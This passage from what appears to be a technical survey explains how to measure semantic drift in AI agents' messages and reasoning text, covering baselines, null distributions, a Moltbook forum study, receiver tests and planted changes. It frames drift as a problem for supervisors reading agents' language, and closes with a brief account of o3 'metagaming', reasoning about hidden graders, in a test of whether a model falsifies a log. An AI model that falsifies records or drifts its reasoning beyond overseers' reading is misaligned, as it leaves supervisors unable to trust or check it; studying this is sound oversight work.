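Fixed and moving baselines can give very different results for the same run. Suppose a word's vector turns by 2 degrees between one checkpoint and the next. The moving score, which compares each checkpoint with the previous one, is 1 − cos 2°, or only about 0.0006. But after 45 such steps in one direction, the vector has turned by 90 degrees, and the fixed score, which compares the current checkpoint with the first, is 1, a typical value for unrelated words.

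Adding up the small scores doesn't help, because 45 × 0.0006 is only 0.027. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so one turn of 90 degrees counts more than 1,600 times as much as one turn of 2 degrees. The sum also can't distinguish between paths that end in very different places:

| 45 steps of 2 degrees | Moving score at each step | Sum of moving scores | Fixed score at the end |
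|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 0.0006 | 0.027 | 1 |
| Each in a random direction | 0.0006 | 0.027 | about 0.027 |
| Alternately away and back | 0.0006 | 0.027 | 0.0006 |

If a word's vector turns 2° in a random direction at each of 45 steps, the average cosine between its starting and final positions is (cos 2°)^45, or about 0.973, which corresponds to a turn of roughly 13°. So a word whose vector only jitters stays fairly close to its starting point, while a word with a slow trend can end up with a completely different set of contexts.

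Noise makes slow drift even harder to detect with a moving reference. In the earlier example, where uses of the same word were 0.3 apart, we would need about 700 uses per checkpoint just to reduce the noise to 0.0006, the size of the step. Comparisons with a fixed reference are just as noisy, but the drift accumulates until it exceeds the noise.

A moving reference is better for finding when a change happened. If a developer changes the reward at checkpoint 30 and a word's vector jumps, the moving score peaks only there, whereas the fixed score stays high from then on. The fixed score can also miss later changes. *Semantic Substrate Dynamics Theory* (Russell, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, distinguishes between movement away from a starting point and movement around it. A vector that stays 60 degrees from its starting point always has a fixed score of 0.5, even if it keeps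 moving towards new neighbours. Two training runs can also both score 0.5 while their vectors are up to 120 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 1.5.

Both scores are worth reporting because they are easy to compute once the vectors exist. The fixed score should carry more weight in deciding whether the language has drifted, because a supervisor who learned the agent's usage at the start of training needs to know how much it has changed since.

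### Scores when no meaning has changed

We can't interpret a drift score without knowing what the same method gives for an unchanged word. The *null distribution* is the range of scores that occur when no change of meaning has taken place. Its average is above zero, for reasons that Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017), in *Outta Control*, proved in a few lines. Let x and y be two independent estimates of the same word's vector, both scaled to length 1. Then

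‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2(x · y) = 2δ(x, y)

The expected value of ‖x − y‖² is also twice the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. So

E[δ(x, y)] = Σ_i Var(x_i)

For example, suppose that sampling noise makes an unchanged word's vector come out as (1, 0) half the time and (0.6, 0.8) the other half. The variances of the two entries are 0.04 and 0.16, so the expected cosine distance between two independent estimates is their sum, 0.20. A direct calculation gives the same result, because two estimates differ half the time, and the distance between them is then 0.4.

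The same paper shows how much this noise can distort results. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed two laws about how fast words change between consecutive decades. According to the *law of conformity*, frequent words change more slowly, with the rate of change proportional to frequency raised to an exponent between −1.24 and −0.30, depending on the language and dataset. According to the *law of innovation*, words with more senses change faster than other words of the same frequency, with an exponent between 0.08 and 0.53.

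Dubossarsky and colleagues tested these laws on text in which no word could have changed. They took 10 million five-word sequences of English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them into decades. They then made a second version in which they shuffled the sequences, so that every "decade" contained an even mixture of the whole century. If frequent words really change more slowly, the pattern should appear in the genuine decades and disappear in the shuffled ones. It hardly weakened:

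| Result | Genuine decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variation in change explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Explained by frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Explained by frequency, uncompressed vectors | 8% | 0% |

Most of the effect described by the law of conformity was therefore noise. Rare words have fewer uses, so their vectors are less exact and seem to move more. The bottom row comes from vectors with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, before the researchers compressed them to 300 entries. Compression distorted rare words more than frequent ones, which brought back a false link between frequency and change that the longer vectors had mostly avoided. Dubossarsky had co-proposed another law in 2015, that typical members of a category change less, and its effect also turned out to be much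 weaker.

For a second control, the researchers drew 30 samples of 10 million sequences, all from 1999 fiction, and compared the samples with each other. The correlation between a word's frequency and its supposed change was −0.793 with compressed vectors and −0.915 with simple counts of neighbouring words.

Hamilton and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They warned that frequent words look more stable in compressed count vectors, and based their laws on skip-gram vectors, with each decade's vectors initialized from the previous decade's. Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for skip-gram but give few details, so they may not have tested this exact procedure. Still, Hamilton and colleagues suspected their procedure might have a frequency bias of its own. The laws may describe real but small effects.

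The genuine decades showed more change on average than the shuffled ones, so the method was detecting some real change. The mistake was to assume that a pattern in the scores reflected the language without checking whether noise also produced it.

Researchers can use the same two controls for checkpoints. To shuffle, they pool the messages from two checkpoints, split them at random into two equal groups and recompute each word's score, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If both checkpoints answered the same prompts, researchers should preferably shuffle within each prompt so that both groups cover the same tasks. They should also keep each message whole, because repeated uses of a word in one message tend to be alike and so aren't independent evidence. Researchers can instead sample the same checkpoint twice. This gives a cleaner null distribution when a word's meaning has changed a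 lot, because shuffling mixes the old and new meanings in both groups, which makes their scores vary more.

Each word also needs its own null distribution. A common word with one sense might score 0.001 by chance, while a rare word with several senses might score 0.03. A score of 0.02 would then be remarkable only for the first word.

### Baselines for a training run

A score above the null distribution shows that the messages differ, though the difference may have little to do with reward. Researchers need further comparisons to narrow down the cause:

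| Baseline | How to obtain it | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one checkpoint | Collect two sets of messages from the same checkpoint | Sampling noise |
| Other seeds | Repeat the training with different random numbers | An accident of one run |
| Supervised training to equal performance | Train the same starting model on worked examples until it does equally well | Changes that come with learning the task by any method |
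| Human text | Collect messages from people doing the same task | Wording that the task itself calls for |

Resampling takes little compute and should come first. If a word's score is no higher between two checkpoints than between two samples from the same checkpoint, sampling variation is enough to explain it.

Testing other seeds takes a lot of compute because each one needs a full training run, but it helps to explain a change that has passed the first test. If "clear" moves to the same new contexts in all five runs, something in the task or the reward probably favours the new usage, as with "swordman" in the strategy game. If it moves in every run but to different contexts, the agents are more likely to be settling on arbitrary conventions, like the swapped "left" and "right". If it moves in only one run, a developer could use a different run.

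Comparing a model trained with reward to one trained on supervised examples can help separate language drift from gains in skill. A model that learns to solve harder problems will write about them, so its words will appear in new contexts. Sullivan and Koller therefore compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. However, supervised training also pulls a model towards the language of whoever wrote the examples. A gap between the two models could mean that reward pushed the language away from ordinary usage or that the examples held it in place. Comparing both models with the starting checkpoint shows which one's language changed.

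Comparing an agent's language with human text can show that a change was harmless. An agent that learns to program may start using "land" as programmers do, which would count as drift from the starting checkpoint but not from the human text. The text should come from people doing the same task as the agent with the same information, since general internet text is a poor substitute. It should also come from at least two groups of these people, because people differ from each other too.

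### Drift on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum used by AI agents, is a useful test of these comparisons because the agents' language changes there without training. The agents run on models such as Claude, Gemini and Llama, and their posts don't update the models' weights. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, still found about twice as much drift there as on two forums used by people.

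The researchers divided the first eight weeks of Moltbook into weekly slices and did the same with Reddit. They also used 171 monthly slices from PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. They computed one vector per word and slice with CADE, the later version of compass training, and used two main measures:

- *Drift* is the cosine distance between a word's vectors in neighbouring slices, averaged over all words and all pairs of neighbouring slices.
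- *Neighbourhood stability* compares the word's 25 nearest neighbours in the two slices. It is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either.

They also correlated the size of each step with the size of the next, to test whether large movements tend to follow large movements. They computed this *autocorrelation* for the 200 words with the most drift on each forum.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit | PTT |
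|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Neighbourhood stability | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Drift after shuffling | 0.101 | – | 0.017 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.622 |
| Mean APD with XL-LEXEME | 0.093 | 0.081 | 0.045 |

A stability of 0.268 means that a word kept roughly 11 of its 25 neighbours from one week to the next, compared with about 14 on Reddit. Topic doesn't seem to explain the difference. Drift was between 0.055 and 0.100 in eight separate Reddit communities, four of them on topics similar to Moltbook's, and between 0.172 and 0.235 in 20 Moltbook communities.

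#### The shuffle test

In the shuffle test, Moltbook still had a drift of 0.101, six times as much as PTT. About three quarters of the gap between the two forums was already present in the shuffled data. Subtracting the shuffled values as a rough correction leaves 0.125 for Moltbook and 0.095 for PTT, so Moltbook's drift is about 1.3 times as large instead of twice. Lin and colleagues report no shuffled value for Reddit, which would have been the better comparison because it has the same language and weekly slices as Moltbook.

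It isn't entirely clear what Lin and colleagues shuffled. They call the test a token shuffle but describe it as reordering the time slices. Reordering whole slices should put distant weeks next to each other and so increase the drift between neighbours, or at least not halve it. When Kopteva put Moltbook samples in random order, the average distance between the word frequencies of neighbouring samples rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Lin and colleagues' much lower values suggest that they mixed the text itself, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did.

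#### The young forum

Moltbook was also new, and a new forum might have unstable language whoever writes on it. To test this, Lin and colleagues analysed r/vibecoding, a Reddit community that opened in February 2025. Its drift over its first eight weeks was 0.461, about twice Moltbook's. The researchers rightly reject this figure as a sample-size artefact, because the community had only 25 documents in its first week and 644 in its sixth. This leaves no usable estimate of how much drift to expect from a young human forum. The researchers capped the vocabulary for all the forums, but this doesn't give each word the same number of uses, so uneven samples may have raised the other scores too.

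They use the young forum, r/vibecoding, only for autocorrelation. In its first eight weeks, the forum had a statistically significant autocorrelation of 0.082, while Moltbook's was 0.167 and not significant. They conclude that age alone probably doesn't explain Moltbook's lack of a clear pattern over time. But Moltbook's value is higher, and the two values don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant.

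The researchers also cut a longer Reddit series into eight-week pieces to match Moltbook, and the average autocorrelation fell to 0.021, well below Moltbook's. They interpreted the small overlap between the two ranges as support for their main result, even though the difference is in the opposite direction from that result. With so few weeks, the autocorrelation is too unstable to show much about either forum.

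#### Two methods, two rankings

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with XL-LEXEME for the 500 words that drifted most on each forum. The forums ranked in the same order, but Moltbook's APD was only 15% higher than Reddit's, whereas its CADE drift had been almost 90% higher. APD also rises when a word has several stable senses, so even the 15% difference may not reflect change.

The two methods barely agreed about which words had changed. The correlation between their rankings was 0.106 on Moltbook and 0.104 on Reddit. Some disagreement is inevitable because the test included only words that already had high CADE scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. But a researcher who inspected the top 20 words from each method would probably see two quite different lists.

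On PTT, the correlation was 0.234 among function words such as "or" and 0.186 among content words, but −0.203 across all words. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Function words had high CADE drift but low APD, so pooling them with content words made the correlation negative. Reporting the two kinds of word separately would avoid this problem in checkpoint studies too.

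#### Why the score can't be blamed on training

Lin and colleagues suggest that human communities build up shared meanings over time, while agents with frozen weights never do because their text keeps coming from the same fixed model. This is possible, but other explanations fit the same scores. Chirper, an older forum for ChatGPT-based agents, had a drift of 0.135, much closer to Reddit's 0.120 than to Moltbook's 0.226. Frozen weights alone therefore don't seem to explain why Moltbook's drift was almost twice Reddit's.

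The researchers also assume that the agents have no lasting memory of the forum. However, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) list agent-level memory as one of Moltbook's features in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* We also don't know which models wrote the posts. Lin and colleagues searched the self-introductions of 10,465 agents and could identify the model family, or the software that ran the agent, for only 35% of them. If some owners switched their agents to a newer model during the eight weeks, the language could have changed even if no individual model did.

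Kopteva names two other likely causes. Agents may respond to the same news or platform events, and the mix of posts may change, for instance when automated posts about creating crypto tokens become more common. Several patterns that Kopteva at first seemed to find disappeared under controls. For example, the similarity between posts appeared to rise and fall in a rhythm, but the rhythm disappeared when Kopteva removed the monthly averages instead of a straight-line trend.

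The choice of measure also matters. Li, Li and Zhou averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and found that, after a burst of early growth, these averages were almost identical from day to day, even though individual posts remained varied and phrases kept appearing and disappearing. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, because words can move in different directions while the overall average stays still. But the stability may be partly an artefact, because many embeddings share a large component whatever the text is about. When Kopteva removed this component, the similarity between the averages of consecutive samples fell from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

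How distinct Moltbook's communities appear depends on the baseline. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that they were less distinct from each other than Reddit's, and that their content increasingly failed to match their names. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* found that their vocabularies were growing apart. The communities could be more distinct than they were in the past and still be less distinct than Reddit's.

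Moltbook had a drift score of 0.226, compared with Reddit's 0.120, with no training on the forum. A developer who measured a drift of 0.226 between weekly checkpoints of agents in training therefore couldn't treat the difference from Reddit as strong evidence that reward was changing their language. The score also uses a moving reference, so it doesn't show whether the agents' word use ended up somewhere new or just moved back and forth.

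The developer could find out what training contributed by running a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint on the same tasks, in the same weeks, with the same sample sizes. If the frozen copy also scored 0.226, there would be no reason to attribute the score to training. If it scored 0.12, training would be a much more plausible cause, and the developer could then check whether the words that moved had changed meaning.

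## When a drift score shows a change of meaning

Suppose that "clear" gets a high drift score between an early and a late checkpoint of the warehouse agent, while a frozen copy doing the same work shows no such rise. It would be natural to conclude that the agent now uses "clear" with a different meaning. That conclusion rests on five premises, and there is an objection to each:

1. *The rise is too large to be chance.* Rare words and words with several senses can score highly when nothing has changed, so the word needs its own null distribution.
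2. *Training caused the rise.* The tasks or the software may have changed during the run. A frozen copy on the same tasks answers most of this objection.
3. *The score reflects what the word conveys.* An encoder's vectors mix grammar with meaning, so a change in sentence structure can raise the score too.
4. *New contexts imply a new meaning.* The agent may be writing about different things, or using one of the word's old senses more often.
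5. *The receiver acts on the new meaning.* The receiver may ignore the word, or the sender may simply be wrong about the shelf.

Good baselines can account for chance and for causes other than training, but it is harder to show that a change in a word's contexts reflects a change in its meaning. *Semantic Change and Semantic Stability* (2019) defines semantic change as a change in the mappings between a word, concepts and the world. A log of messages contains only the words, so a text-based measure relies on neighbouring words as indirect evidence of the rest. This evidence can mislead, because a word's meaning can change while its contexts stay the same, or vice versa.

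### A swap that leaves no trace in the text

After the guide and the fetcher swap "left" and "right", the guide still writes each sentence half the time, so the early log and the late log are two samples from the same distribution of text. Any measure computed from the text alone will treat them like two samples from a single checkpoint:

- *Perplexity* stays the same, because the sentences and their frequencies are the same.
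- *Aligned word vectors* don't move, because "left" follows "The key is on the" in both logs.
- *APD* is no higher between the logs than within one of them, because a frozen encoder always computes the same vector for "left" in the same sentence.

A larger sample or a better encoder wouldn't help.

The swap becomes visible only if the two words had different contexts to begin with. Suppose that the left drawer is by the window and the right drawer is by the door, and that the guide mentions this in a share s of its messages. "Left" then occurs near "window" at the early checkpoint and near "door" at the late one. If we count how often "key", "window" and "door" occur near "left", the row per message changes from (1, s, 0) to (1, 0, s). The cosine distance between the two rows is

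1 − 1/(1 + s²) = s²/(1 + s²)

This is 0.5 if the guide always mentions the window or the door, 0.2 if it does so half the time, and 0.01 if it does so in one message out of ten. Perplexity would hardly change even in the first case, because an outside language model has no information about the room. It would rise only where people write one of the words more often than the other, as in "British drivers keep to the left".

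Even a clear rise in the distance wouldn't show what had changed. In the sentence "The key is on the right, by the window", "right" might now mean the left side, or "window" might now mean the door. Someone might also have moved the furniture, or the guide might have started describing the room from the opposite wall. The text fits all four explanations equally well.

Encoders trained on human text pose a further difficulty because they represent words largely by their human senses. In *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024) measured how strong this tendency is. They replaced words in ordinary sentences, such as "cat" with "chair" in "The cat was purring loudly", and computed the cosine distance between the vectors of the original word and its replacement. If the encoder relied mainly on context, the vector for "chair" would be close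 to the one for "cat".

For random replacements, the distance stayed about equally high in every layer of the network, so the context had little or no effect on the vector. A word with a completely new use therefore keeps much of its old representation, and Periti and colleagues expect this to make researchers underestimate semantic change. Synonyms and opposites were much closer to the original words. On a scale where an average random replacement scores about 1, their distances for nouns, adjectives and adverbs began at about 0.6–0.8 and fell to 0.5–0.6 in later layers. Among adverbs, opposites were about as close as synonyms.

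A swap of "left" and "right" would be hard to detect from word vectors, because the two words have similar vectors in the same sentence and exchanging them moves neither very far. XL-LEXEME would probably be even less sensitive, since its training makes its vectors mainly reflect human word senses. It should represent "on the right, by the window" as a normal use of "right" even if the agent means "left", because the phrase looks normal to any outside reader.

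### High scores without a new meaning

The opposite error is common in historical work. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, scored 690 English words from the 1960s to the 2000s by combining APD with a measure based on the distance between averages. The word "cell" gained its telephone sense in this period, but its score between the 1990s and the 2000s was 0.695, slightly below the average of about 0.70 for all words. The highest scores, up to 0.794, went to words such as "banish", "designate" and "subsequently". Kutuzov and colleagues conclude that these methods often give high scores to words with no new dictionary sense, or only a doubtful one.

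A cutoff low enough to catch "cell" would also have flagged roughly half the vocabulary. The change is easier to see when the word's score is compared with its scores between earlier decades, which were 0.673, 0.669 and 0.672. The researchers confirmed the new sense by reading about 20 uses from each visible cluster, which worked because the sentences mentioned phones. Reading 20 uses of "The shelf is clear" wouldn't reveal that the warehouse agent now uses "clear" to mean that a shelf needs nothing.

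New topics can cause false alarms. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* (2021) describes the German word "Angriffswaffe" ("offensive weapon"), which referred to swords and spears in the older text and appeared in discussions of nuclear arms in the newer text. Two methods flagged the word as having changed meaning, although it meant the same in both texts. The paper also reports false alarms among words that occur in a very wide range of contexts, such as "neunjährig" ("nine-year-old").

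A word can also score highly because its contexts have become narrower. *Short-Term Meaning Shift* (2018) found words that people had come to use almost exclusively for one person or event, with no change in meaning. An agent that spends a week on one customer's complaint could easily produce the same effect. The paper suggests measuring how varied a word's new contexts are, since a narrow range indicates a false alarm. This test is less reliable for agents, because a private code word might also occur in very few contexts.

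A change in how often a word takes each of its old senses needs separate treatment. Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2020), in *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data*, use the same two measures as the SemEval tasks: graded change in a word's sense proportions, and binary change, the gain or loss of a sense. They count a change as binary only if a sense is absent from one text and accounts for at least 10% of uses in the other. If an agent moves from gardening tasks to factory tasks, its use of "plant" could get a high graded score with no binary change. A supervisor who knows both senses will still understand the messages if the context shows which one applies.

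This difference limits how accurate any cutoff can be. Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues (2020), in *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, took the official graded scores from the SemEval competition and found the cutoff for each language that best separated words with a gained or lost sense from the rest. These cutoffs classified 87.6% of the words correctly on average. So even with perfect graded scores, a cutoff would misclassify about one word in eight. Their own system, which won the competition's classification task, set the cutoff at the average similarity of the test words. A rule like that will flag some words in any comparison, including one between two samples from the same checkpoint.

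More interpretable methods also make both kinds of error. When Phan-Tat and colleagues compared words by their grammatical relations, the Swedish noun "kokärt" scored highly because it appeared in different contexts, though its meaning was stable. "Motiv" had shifted in meaning from "reason" towards "artistic subject", but the method underestimated the change. In their critique of the SemEval data, Phan-Tat and colleagues recommend also requiring systems to identify the uses that account for a detected change. This would help in studying agents, because an investigator needs particular messages to test.

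Learning professional jargon or better reasoning has a similar effect. An agent that learns to verify its sums will write "check" before calculations as well as in phrases like "check the shelf", so the word's vector will move even though it keeps its ordinary meaning. Developers use reward training to get such improvements, so successful training should raise many drift scores for harmless reasons.

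### Testing what a receiver does with a word

A *receiver test* checks whether a message's meaning has changed by measuring what a reader or listener does with it. The simplest version replaces the agent's trained partner with a listener that has learned only from human language. Lazaridou and colleagues made such a listener for their image-guessing game by training it on distinctive human captions and then freezing it. With the speaker trained on captions and reward together, the frozen listener scored 71%, the same as people and far below the trained partner. Across speakers, the frozen listener's results significantly predicted people's results.

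The frozen listener wasn't a perfect substitute for people. For the speaker trained with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, it scored 77% and people scored 69%. It became less reliable when it also supplied the reward. In that experiment, the speaker trained on both captions and reward reached 80% with the frozen listener but only 68% with people. The listener that tests for drift should therefore be different from the one that trains the speaker.

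An early checkpoint of the fetcher could serve as this listener in the drawer game. Paired with the late guide, it would open the wrong drawer every time, so this test detects the swap that text-based measures miss. The listener may also fail because the grammar has broken down or because it doesn't know a technical term. The pattern of errors helps identify the cause, since a swapped word leads to consistently wrong choices and an unreadable one to random choices.

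Researchers can also compare words with recorded states and actions, without a substitute listener. For each message containing "left", they look up where the key was. If "left" and "right" have swapped meanings, the share with the key on the left would fall from 100% at the early checkpoint to 0% at the late one. This works only if the log records the relevant fact. If "Mike has a hat" has come to refer to the brightness of the picture, a table of hats and colours won't show it. Researchers also need to check what the guide observed, because a faulty sensor that made it report the wrong side would produce the same table as a swap.

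In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, an audit accepts a term only if an upper confidence bound on two agents' disagreement rate is below a limit. With a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, even agents that never disagree need 52 comparisons to pass. In the paper's simulation, two agents with identical usage and a little random noise got only 3.8 of six colour terms accepted on average, so failing the test isn't good evidence of drift. If both agents changed a term's meaning in the same way, researchers would have to compare their answers with human answers about the same events to detect it.

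It also matters whether a test asks the agent to produce a word or respond to one. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught artificial learners invented words such as "slithy" for groups of images. Vera then tested them on both naming an image and finding an image for a word, using randomized labels and mismatched pairs as controls. Methods that did well at one task weren't always best at the other. Similarly, an agent might still name the left side correctly even though its response to the word "left" has changed.

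A match between words and actions doesn't prove that the receiver used the words. If the fetcher can see the key through a gap in the drawer, it will open the left drawer whenever the guide writes "left", but it would have opened that drawer without the message. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, defines *positive signaling* as messages carrying information about what the sender observes or does, and *positive listening* as messages affecting the receiver. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) showed in experiments that agents can have positive signaling without positive listening.

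That paper proposes measuring the *causal influence of communication*, the effect of messages on the receiver's actions. In the drawer game, a researcher would keep the key in one place, send "left" and then "right", and see whether the fetcher changes drawers, which would show that the word affects its choice. If the fetcher opens the same drawer both times, it isn't relying on the word, though a change in how the guide uses "left" is still worth knowing about.

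Removing a word is a cruder test of influence, because it can show that the word contributed something but not what it meant. Sullivan and Koller mention a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from frontier models' reasoning considerably lowered the models' performance. They take this as a sign that the models could read the passages. But the removal also shortened the reasoning, so the passages' length may have mattered more than their words. Replacing the passages with unrelated text of similar length, as Sullivan and Koller did with their own models' workings, would help separate these explanations.

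Replacing a word with its synonym tests its meaning more directly. In the warehouse, a researcher could change "The shelf is clear" to "The shelf is empty". If the second agent sends nothing after "clear" but a delivery after "empty", it no longer treats the two words as synonyms. The researcher could then test whether "clear" has come to mean "well stocked" by substituting that phrase and checking that the agent again sends nothing. The same replacements at an early checkpoint serve as a control. Without this control, a different response could mean only that the agent has rarely seen "empty" in these messages and handles it badly.

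Someone still has to think of the right replacement. Periti and colleagues use a text-based method to find candidates. They insert possible replacements into sentences from both periods and rank them by how much their distance from the original word has changed. For "land", the replacements suggest a shift from real estate towards a realm or country. The score based on these rankings correlated with the official English change scores at up to 0.741, so the candidates are probably a reasonable place to start. However, they came from dictionaries, so they might not include a private meaning.

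### Asking a model what a word means

The researcher could also ask the agent what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using invented words whose effects they controlled. In *neologism learning*, researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the new word's embedding until a request containing the word, such as "Give me a ~short answer", produces the behaviour shown in a set of examples.

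The team did this for seven behaviours, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and 2,100 examples for each behaviour. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the examples.

The researchers then asked Gemma to define the words, although its training had included no definitions. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemma described responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers checked such descriptions with *plug-in evaluation*, which puts the description in place of the word and measures whether the behaviour stays the same. A second model first condensed Gemma's answers to a questionnaire into one instruction for each word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best one-word synonym for each closed 39%.

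So a model can sometimes describe a meaning that it learned only from examples, but its definition can pass plug-in evaluation and still be wrong. The instruction for wrong answers scored 127%, more than the examples themselves, because it called for replies such as a random word or a string of characters. Those replies are wrong answers, but not the kind the model had learned from the examples. A good test would also measure behaviour that the definition shouldn't change.

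*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method with Mistral 7B. The model gave sensible synonyms, such as "brief" and "succinct", for a word used to request short answers. When asked to define a word used to request child-friendly answers, the model sometimes invented words, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily".

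When asked what an ordinary word like "left" means, the guide can also repeat the definition it learned from human text, even if it uses the word differently in the drawer game. Hewitt and colleagues included the trained request in their questions to make sure the new meaning was active. For the same reason, questions to an agent should come in the middle of the task, and even a convincing answer should be checked with a replacement test.

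In the same study, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers, and it listed "lack". When they tried "Give me a lack answer" on Gemma without the new word, the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because models respond to them in a way that people wouldn't expect.

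The effect on a second model is impressive because it shows that "lack" wasn't just a quirk of Gemma. An odd request doesn't seem to shorten answers by itself, since asking Gemma for "a record answer" closed none of the gap to one-sentence answers. It is less clear that the meaning is foreign to people. "A lack answer" isn't normal English, but someone who had to guess what it meant might well choose a short reply. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect comes from human text, later training, the way both models handle unusual requests, or something else. To call it drift, researchers would need to find that the effect was absent at an earlier checkpoint.

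### Planting changes to test the detector

A detector is hard to evaluate on real training runs because nobody knows in advance which words have changed meaning. Researchers can avoid this problem with a *planted change*, in which they alter a word's meaning on purpose. Early studies using methods for historical language change took two different words and relabelled the uses of one as uses of the other. The second word usually gained a sense unrelated to its old one, which is easier to detect than most real changes.

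Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde made the changes more realistic by using senses that a word already has. They started with SemCor, about 700,000 words of English text in which annotators had marked the senses of more than 200,000 words. For "plant", they could put the sentences about factories in one half of the collection and those about vegetation in the other, which gives both a binary change and the largest possible graded change, 1.0. To keep a word stable, they divided its sentences at random. In their small example, this left "plant" with a graded score of 0.14.

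The resulting test set has 148 words, far more than the 37 English words in SemEval. The best method, skip-gram with Procrustes alignment, reached a correlation of 0.451 with the planted change. The average over all methods was 0.159, below the 0.349 from ranking words by their number of senses. The way the researchers split the text made words with many senses change more. They therefore recommend reporting how well the number of senses and the change in frequency predict the planted change on their own, and crediting a detector only for what it adds.

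Periti and colleagues simulated changes of meaning of different sizes in 46 words by inserting them into other words' contexts with varying probability. From the encoder's third layer onwards, the distance between a word's average vectors tracked the amount of change. Clustering the uses by sense mostly failed. It usually produced only two clusters, and the few significant correlations were an artefact. Periti and colleagues suggest that a simple distance can detect a strange use even when the encoder represents it poorly, while clustering needs a usable representation of the new sense. This is a good reason not to rely on clustering alone for agents with private meanings.

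In newer work, language models write the test sentences. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* describes studies in which models generate plausible sentences for a particular sense and period, and an encoder then measures the change. The same approach could supply natural-sounding messages whose meaning is chosen in advance.

A test for agents could then run as follows:

1. Collect two sets of messages from the same checkpoint on the same tasks, along with what the sender observed.
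2. Choose a group of words and give each a new meaning in a known share of its uses in the second set, from 0% to 100%. For example, write "clear" in some of the messages that report a well-stocked shelf.
3. Add decoys, where the contexts change but the meaning doesn't, such as a new topic or a different mix of old senses.
4. Set each detector's cutoff so that it flags 5% of the untouched words.
5. Plot the share of planted changes that it finds against the share of uses altered, and report how many decoys it flags.

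The curve matters because small changes are much harder to detect. Suppose that every ordinary use of a word has the vector (1, 0), and that a share α of the later uses have a new meaning with the vector (0, 1). APD is then α, and the distance between averages is 1 − (1 − α)/√((1 − α)² + α²). If the change is instead a swap of two words with interchangeable contexts, both measures stay at zero:

| Share of uses altered | APD | Distance between averages | Either measure, for a swap with the same contexts |
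|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With 100 uses per slice, sampling noise can easily produce a distance of 0.004 between averages, so it would be hard to detect a change in 10% of uses with this measure. For the swap, any text-based detector would report a change 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate, however many uses the researchers altered.

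A receiver test would detect the swap, but it also needs many messages when few uses have changed. If 1% of uses have changed, a listener who misunderstands every altered message and no others has a 95% chance of making at least one error in 300 messages. If the listener already makes errors on 5% of messages, the change raises the error rate only to about 6%. Detecting that rise 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 3,400 messages.

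Rewriting messages changes only the sender's side, so to plant a convention that two agents share, researchers would also have to teach it to a receiver. Neologism learning is a precise way to do this. They could add a new word whose embedding starts as a copy of the one for "clear", train it to mean "needs nothing", and print it as "clear" in the log. An outside reader would see an ordinary word, but the researchers would know which uses had the new meaning.

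Nobody seems to have published such a detection curve for agents' messages. The nearest attempt is a simulation in *Verifiable Semantics* in which the meaning of a term changed partway through 50 rounds. Disagreement on the accepted terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, then fell back to about 2% after a new audit removed the changed term. The paper also describes an experiment with two copies of a small Qwen model fine-tuned on different labels for online content, where only two of six terms passed the test. These agents had learned to disagree with each other, so the experiments don't show how often any method would detect a meaning that two agents had changed together.

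## What has been found in the reasoning text of large models

Developers of the largest models rarely release raw reasoning text and almost never release checkpoints from a training run, so most of what outsiders know about drift in these models comes from excerpts and counts that the developers chose to publish. Some findings concern word frequency, and others concern legibility. Only a few concern meaning, and most of those lack a test of what the word does.

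### New uses for ordinary words in o3

The best evidence of changed meaning comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked o3's reasoning text during a part of its reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about grading or supervision that lies outside the task's scenario. In one test, researchers check whether the model falsifies a log when the measurements it has to record exceed a permitted limit. The model is metagaming if its reasoning text mentions a hidden program that might score its answer.

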